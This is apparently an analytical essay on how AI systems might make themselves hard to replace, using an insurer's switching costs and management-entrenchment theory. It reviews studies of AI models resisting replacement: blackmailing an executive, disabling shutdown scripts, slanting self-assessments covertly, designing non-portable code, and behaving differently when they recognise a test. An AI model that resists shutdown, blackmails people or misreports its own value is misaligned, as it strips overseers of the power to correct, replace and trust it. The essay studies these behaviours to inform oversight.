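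Two papers give some reason to worry about this. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) found that many models, including downloadable ones, cited switching costs in the role of the system in use and dismissed them in the role of its replacement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system that predicts a change to its reward might withhold information to prevent the change.

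The insurer can still use its formulas if it gets the estimate elsewhere. Its own staff can price the work, and a rival can quote a fixed price for the part it would do. The rival has an incentive to quote too low, but under a fixed price it has to cover any overrun itself. Asking the present system for a list of connections is also fairly safe, since a programmer can check each one. The system's opinion on whether moving is worthwhile is much harder to check.

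### When the cost reacts to the plan

Keeping a second system ready was worth $2.7m to the insurer because it cut the switching cost from $8m to $2m. Suppose the current system can read managers' emails and starts moving more work into its own memory once a trial of the second system begins. If this raised the switching cost from $2m to $6m, keeping the second system ready would be worth only $0.6m. If the switching cost rose above about $6.3m, keeping the second system ready would be worth less than the $0.5m the insurer spends on it.

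People react to such plans too. Fulghieri and Hodrick (2006) model a divisional manager who can make the sale of her division less likely because losing it would leave her worse off. Economists call the resulting losses "influence costs". So the assumption was never quite true, even for ordinary firms, but an agent with access to every workflow could change hundreds of them before anyone read the trial's first results.

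Before it announces a trial, the insurer should export its notes, save a sample of past claims and record what its experienced staff know. These records will stay useful however the system responds, provided the system can't alter them. The insurer can also compare the designs the system proposed before and after it could have learned of the trial. More non-portable designs afterwards would be a warning, though the work may also have changed for other reasons.

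### When the supplier and its system pull in different directions

If the system always served the supplier's interests, the insurer would have only one party to bargain with. But a system that served the insurer faithfully would recommend a better rival when one appeared, even though its supplier would lose a $4m account. The insurer gains from this difference between the system's interests and the supplier's, and the supplier has a reason to remove that difference through training.

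A system could also work against both its supplier and its customer. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API, it wanted customers to move off a model that was expensive to run. A system that acted to keep its own version in use would get in the way of such an upgrade, and the supplier would have as much reason as the customer to stop it. Migliarini and colleagues found that models accepted successors from their own supplier more readily than those from rivals, but could not tell whether this came from deliberate tuning.

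*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) explains why a supplier may not know which of these systems it is selling. Developers build agents to optimize something, but can't be sure what the finished agent is optimizing. A supplier might promise in good faith that its system favours portable designs but be wrong.

The insurer can still hold the supplier to a promise about results rather than a general assurance about the system. The contract could require that a named rival model complete 95% of a random sample of the insurer's routines, with a refund if it falls short. The supplier would then have a reason to find and correct the problem, whatever the cause.

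### The comparison with employees

An economist could object that firms already depend on employees, who are also assets that adapt, look after themselves and have skills specific to the firm. There is already a theory about how employees make themselves hard to replace.

Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, give the example of a secretary who designs a filing system that nobody else can understand, but they write mainly about senior managers. Someone who fears hold-up invests too little in specific assets, whereas managers spend the shareholders' money, so the theory predicts that they will invest too much. A chief executive who is good at running railways, for example, may upgrade the railway when the shareholders would do better with a dividend.

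To illustrate their model, suppose another $1m of specialized equipment adds $0.9m to profits under the present manager but only $0.4m under a replacement. The firm loses $0.1m on the equipment, while the manager's advantage over the replacement grows by $0.5m. If the manager can bargain for a fifth of that increase, the investment brings $100,000 in extra pay. A manager who owns 1% of the firm loses only about $2,000 on the shares, counting both the equipment loss and the extra pay. The investment stays attractive to the manager unless they own at least half the firm.

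The insurer's AI system also builds with someone else's money, so this theory fits it better than the standard account of hold-up does. Some of the theory's remedies also apply. Shleifer and Vishny suggest that firms ration what a division can invest, partly so that they can watch a manager's performance before allowing more. The insurer could let the system set up ten routines, have people test them on a rival's model, and only then allow another ten. Shleifer and Vishny also recommend choosing managers whose own aims lead them to good investments. For an AI system, that means testing its design habits before buying it.

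The comparison is weaker in other respects, one being that an AI system can be copied. No single copy is indispensable, so the insurer avoids the problem of the mine manager who demands a huge pay rise. But copies are poor checks on one another. If two independent reviewers each miss 20% of the non-portable designs, only 4% get past both. Two copies of the same model may miss the same designs, in which case 20% would get past both.

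Pay is a bigger difference between people and AI systems. A firm can offer the secretary a bonus for explaining the filing system, or a chief executive generous severance to make leaving less frightening. Hadfield and Koh point out that informal cooperation between people usually depends on being able to transfer money, while developers typically train agents on narrow goals. A bonus gives no incentive to an AI system that gains nothing from money. Such a system won't demand a pay rise either, but that may be the smaller problem. Shleifer and Vishny argue that the pay a manager extracts may be small compared with the waste from investing in the wrong things, and the waste can occur even if nobody extracts extra pay.

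Dismissing an AI system is simpler than dismissing a person, since there is no notice period or tribunal. The insurer can also test a replacement on past claims. But the threat of dismissal does less to improve an AI system's behaviour. A worker who expects to need a reference has a reason to leave the files in order. An AI system that doesn't try to stay in use has no reason to respond to the threat, and one that does might respond by making itself harder to replace.

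The law also treats employees and AI systems differently. An employee who sabotages a handover breaks a duty that a court can enforce. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents have no comparable legal identity, and that few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor control. The insurer might have trouble recovering its loss from a supplier that hadn't foreseen the system's behaviour. Legislators could make a registered person or company answer for each agent, or allow agents to hold assets that a court could seize. The second option would make an agent slightly more like an employee, but the threat of losing its assets would deter it only if it tended to protect them.

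The theory of entrenchment therefore predicts fairly well what a goal-directed system might do inside one firm. It is less useful for remedies, because several of them rely on a person wanting money, a good reference or a clear conscience.

### One system in many firms

A secretary's filing system affects one office, but the same AI model may work for a hundred insurers. If it makes the same design choices for all of them, each insurer's switching cost rises from $9m to $12m. A rival system worth $10m more to each insurer would have won all hundred customers at the original switching cost, but it wins none at the higher one. A company that foresaw this might never build the rival. Each insurer would then lose the $1m it could have gained by switching at the original cost, and would have no better system to compare with its own.

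Hadfield and Koh suggest that other firms' choices could also matter because agents of one type may work better with others of the same type. If the insurer's garages and lawyers all used the same model as the insurer, an otherwise better rival model might be worse at exchanging documents with them. Keeping its own prompts portable would do little to protect the insurer from this network effect.

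*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of reasoning to society as a whole. It argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system scheming to take it. Firms that keep close human oversight may lose business to firms that don't. Copying an AI system takes only computing power, while training a person takes years. Employers also face payroll taxes and safety rules that have few equivalents for AI. People stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which makes the switch to AI more necessary.

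The insurer's $4m estimate for replacing dismissed claims handlers assumes that there are suitable people to recruit. If hardly anyone trained for such work for ten years, the loss of skills could make the cost much higher without any decision by the insurer or its supplier. The assumption that specificity depends only on technology and the two parties' choices would then fail, even if the AI system had no goals.

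Kulveit and colleagues argue their case without measurements, and their conclusion that this could end in human extinction requires many more steps than the insurer's case. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique, points out that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues' point about individual decisions is easier to accept. A hundred insurers can each make the right choice at the prices they face and still end up with fewer alternatives than any of them wanted.

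### Can the supplier's profit motive explain it all?

Another objection is that none of this requires the AI to have goals. Suppliers already have a reason to make their products harder to leave, as in Cabral's model. Hydari and Muzaffar also attribute the power to exploit specific investments to the company that owns the AI platform. If the insurer finds that most of its 80 routines work with only one supplier's models, the simplest explanation is that the supplier designed its product that way or saw no reason to prevent it.

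This is a strong explanation of lock-in because it relies on a motive that everyone agrees suppliers have, and it leads to the same $12m. Lock-in may not even require the supplier to intend it. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which some machines copy themselves too readily. If buyers can't fully distinguish these machines from the useful ones, the over-copying machines spread until the economy produces only machines.

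Something milder could happen with AI systems. Suppose 50 insurers use a model that tends to propose portable designs, and 50 use one that doesn't. When a rival worth $10m more appears, the first 50 switch and the others stay. The only old systems still in use are then the ones that are hard to leave, although nobody planned it.

The cause of the lock-in still matters for choosing a remedy. A supplier that created it on purpose will respond to a contract penalty or the loss of new customers. If the lock-in came from a carelessly designed training reward, the supplier can score the system on portability during training. Neither remedy is as reliable against a system that steers towards its own continued use, because the supplier may believe it has fixed the problem when the system has only found another way to make itself hard to replace.

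The insurer can look for evidence in the system's designs. A supplier gains from designs that all its own versions can run but rival systems can't. It gains little from designs that make its own upgrades difficult. If the system kept proposing designs that only its current version could run while the supplier was trying to retire that version, the supplier's profit motive would be a poor explanation. Carelessness could still explain the designs, so the insurer should also start rejecting them and see how the system responds.

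Counting the rejected designs isn't enough, because a system could make the 53 least important routines portable and leave the other 27 in a form only it can run. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise a similar difficulty with using a system's requests for human input as a sign that it shares people's aims, since it could ask often about matters on which it already agrees with them and act alone on the rest. The insurer should therefore have a rival's model run the routines that would cost most to rebuild, and check whether the total cost of leaving falls with the number of non-portable designs. If the cost stays up because undocumented exceptions have multiplied elsewhere, carelessness becomes a less convincing explanation.

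## Judging whether present AI systems act to avoid replacement

The insurer can't tell from its own 80 routines whether its AI system is acting to stay in use, because carelessness or the supplier's profit motive could have produced the same routines. Researchers can get closer to an answer because they control the circumstances. They let a model learn that someone is about to replace it, give it a way to interfere, and change one detail at a time.

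### The experiments of 2025

The best-known example is Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, in which AI agents acted against the organization they worked for. Anthropic tested 16 major models in invented crises. In one, a model working for a company learned of a plan to replace it and of an executive's affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, tried to blackmail the executive when they had no other way to achieve their assigned goal, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026).

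The study also tested the threat of replacement separately from disagreement about goals. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, report that either alone was enough to produce harmful actions, and that rules against such conduct reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it. But *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that harmful action was the only option that preserved the model's goal. The models may therefore have been solving the problem they were given, and some justified their actions by their value to the company.

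In another 2025 experiment, Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 disabled or rewrote the script in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. The size of this drop suggests that o3 interfered mostly because it had no clear rule about whether finishing the problems or shutting down came first. That explanation fits Grok 4 less well, since it interfered about 90% of the time even when strongly instructed to allow the shutdown.

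### Newer models, newer scenarios

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran two of Anthropic's scenarios on four newer models and recorded no harmful action in 48 runs. The paper suggests that developers may now train their models to refuse these well-known scenarios. The result is also weaker evidence than 48 runs would suggest, because only 24 involved blackmail, and the 12 of those that used the paper's own prompting method stopped before the model had finished deciding. If models still chose blackmail 20% of the time, the other 12 runs would include no blackmail about 7% of the time (0.8^12 ≈ 0.07).

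Zhang and colleagues wrote new scenarios in which a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to hand its work to a replacement, and the agent can act through software tools. They count it as self-preservation when the agent prevents, delays or reverses its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever its reason. Agents did this in 26.4% of 6,944 runs across 15 models, and in 70% of those cases the step the person needed never took place. The self-preservation rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

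Some of these cases are benign. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, but in 43% of those cases it handed the decision back to the person, which the researchers counted as delay but a manager might prefer. Without those handovers, its rate would be about 35%.

To find out whether agents were protecting themselves, the researchers compared pairs of scenarios that differed in who or what stood to lose.

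| Task | Agent distorted the task when it stood to lose | Agent distorted the task otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a knowledge test | 24% | 5% |
| Labelling transcripts to train a monitoring tool | 21% | 7% |
| Listing services to keep in a cost cut | 51% | 64% |

The first pair compared runs in which a high score led to the agent's replacement and deletion with runs in which it led to nothing. The comparison is good evidence that the threat itself changed what some agents did. In the third pair, agents protected an ordinary tool at least as often as themselves. Agents resisted deleting their memory in 54% of runs when it held a clinic's only copy of some notes, but in 10% when it didn't. Some of what looks like self-preservation is therefore concern for the work, which an employer might want.

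The researchers built most of the scenarios to encourage self-preservation, with permanent deletion at stake and nobody reviewing the agent's actions, so the 26.4% figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. In the 12 scenarios they varied, agents blocked the required step in 24% of runs when they faced deletion and in 12% when they faced restriction instead. When an insurer changes supplier, the old model keeps working for other customers, so the lower figure is probably closer to the insurer's case.

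The rate also fell, to about 16%, when the step would happen automatically unless the agent intervened. The insurer should therefore schedule a handover itself rather than ask the current system to do it.

### Advice about replacement

Migliarini and colleagues studied the advice models give instead of their actions. They showed each of 23 models the same test scores for two systems, first telling the model that it was the system in use and then that it was the proposed replacement. The replacement always scored better on average, by up to five percentage points. They measured how often, in 1,000 such comparisons, a model recommended keeping the old system when told it was that system but replacing it when told it was the replacement. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and exceeded 40% for 13 of the 23 models.

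Researchers also asked models to judge the two systems as outsiders. These verdicts usually matched the ones models gave when assigned the role of the replacement, so most of the bias came from models defending the system in use when assigned its role. But a model may defend that system simply because it is playing the role it was given.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. One Qwen model's rate fell from 76.6% to 32.1% when it was instructed to accept replacement, and to 67.9% when the instructions described the new model as a fine-tuned version of the old one. For a version trained to reason at length, the instruction to accept replacement lowered the rate from 33.2% to 3.2%.

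A low score doesn't guarantee good advice either. In a separate test that used real models' scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often accepted replacement by models that scored worse. The insurer could get bad advice from a system that accepts replacement too readily, as well as from one that resists it.

An agent's biased advice can be hard to spot in records of its actions. When Zhang and colleagues asked agents to assess themselves or say whether the organization should keep them, 65% of the self-preservation cases were covert. An agent might file the report as requested but slant it in its own favour. Checks of the tool records flagged only about a quarter of these cases. The insurer could have an outside reviewer compare the two systems without knowing which one is in use.

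### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes an experiment may behave differently in real work. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it described as real, but in only 6.5% of those it described as a test. Later that year, Anthropic said it had withheld the full results of similar tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognized that it was being tested (quoted in Willison 2025).

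In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, an examination of the model's internal workings linked its recognition of a test to something it did, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) gives these figures and objects that Anthropic doesn't report how much recognising a test changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

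Identifying a scenario as a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the written reasoning of Kimi K3 and a Qwen model described nearly every run as a probable test, yet the models showed self-preservation in 29% and 48% of runs, respectively. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the self-preservation rate only from 68% to 60%.

Records of real use avoid the problem and are mostly reassuring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model worked around safeguards or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses the company monitored. It did so to finish users' tasks, not to pursue a goal of its own. Nobody reported that Claude resisted its removal from the Pentagon, either. But this kind of monitoring looks for broken rules, so it would not flag a system for proposing a design that only it can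 run, since that breaks no rule.

### A steady preference for hard-to-replace designs

The $12m switching cost came from many small design choices. Whether a system resorts to blackmail or resists shutdown in an invented crisis may not predict whether it would make such choices or write portable routines instead. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that the two studies of self-preservation it reviews, including Anthropic's, tested only reactions to an immediate threat, not long-term preventive action.

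The nearest measurement comes from programming. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, asked models to write programs for 20 jobs, such as storing files, that several companies' services could do. They compared each model with three models that had no tie to those companies:

bias = model's use of its own provider's services − use of the same services by the unaffiliated models

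When writing single pieces of code, six of the ten affiliated models showed a statistically significant bias towards their own provider, of up to 18.8 percentage points. When agents built ten-file programs, all seven affiliated models tested favoured their own provider, and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the largest bias, at 39.2 points. Once this model had used a Google service in the first file, Google's services made up about 90% of its choices in later files that had no technical need for them. Listing the alternatives in the prompt didn't reliably reduce the bias. An earlier study, *The Invisible Hand* (2025), found that models sometimes replaced services already in a user's code with ones from providers they favoured.

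A bias of 39.2 points would affect about 31 of the insurer's 80 routines. Twenty-seven non-portable designs were enough to raise its switching cost above the $10m that a better rival would be worth. A steady bias of this size could therefore matter more to the insurer than a rare dramatic act.

But choosing Google's storage ties a customer to Google's cloud, not to Gemini, because another company's model can use the same storage. Nothing indicated to the models that anyone planned to replace them, and their training could explain their choices. Catal and colleagues say that their results aren't evidence of intent and that they didn't measure the cost of moving.

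No published study seems to have measured whether models prefer designs that make the models themselves harder to replace. Researchers could test this fairly simply by asking a model to design several hundred routines, telling it in half the cases that the company plans to replace it and in the other half that the company will keep it. They would then have a rival's model run each routine and record the cost of making it work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of portable designs from 60% to 50%, at the 5% significance level, they would need about 390 designs in each half. A supplier could run a study of this size, but one insurer with 80 routines would have too few to do it alone.

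Until someone runs such an experiment, the case against assuming that an AI system is a passive asset is stronger for the advice it gives than for the routines it designs. The insurer has good reason not to treat its system's advice about replacement as neutral, but it has no direct evidence that the system designs routines to protect itself. It therefore has to justify its limit on non-portable designs by their ordinary accumulation and the supplier's incentives.

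### Aims that come from training

Training can give a model a general aim that its developers didn't intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. One copy learned that its grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewarded finishing tasks, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

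| Version | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. In tests of programming style, later versions also sided more with the grader against users and developers, though this trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

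None of this concerned replacement. A model that sought a grader's approval would help replace itself if it believed the grader rewarded that. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might instead seek approval to avoid modification, but their measure can't distinguish this from seeking approval for its own sake. They also tested unfinished versions of o3, not the version customers used.

Training can instil resistance to replacement more directly. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on short replies that treated the model's continued operation as worth preserving. In tests using 36 longer conversations about subjects such as shutdown and migration, the behaviour carried over, and models argued that replacement would lose accumulated context and working relationships. Those are real switching costs, so the argument could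 be correct even if the model making it is biased.

### The protest over GPT-4o

A model can become harder to replace without having any goal, as OpenAI found when it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models*, collected 150 posts in English and Japanese from the next two days and found that users often described the model as a trusted partner or even a boyfriend. The sample can't show how common such feelings were. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that the change also broke some users' carefully built workflows.

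OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o. When it moved to retire the model again in February 2026, a small group of users campaigned to keep it. Fortune (2026) reports that a podcast host interviewing Sam Altman said thousands of messages about the model were arriving during the recording.

GPT-4o's warm manner helped cause users' attachment to it, but the episode can be explained without assuming that the model was trying to create that attachment. Readers also protest when a newspaper drops its crossword, and a crossword has no aims. The attachment was still a switching cost, and part of it fell on OpenAI, which had to keep running a model it wanted to retire.

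If the insurer's claims handlers become attached to their present system, the insurer can let them try the replacement early and keep the old system available for an extra month, for about $333,000. The extra month would be a poor remedy if the system itself acted to stay in use, because it would give the system more time to do so.
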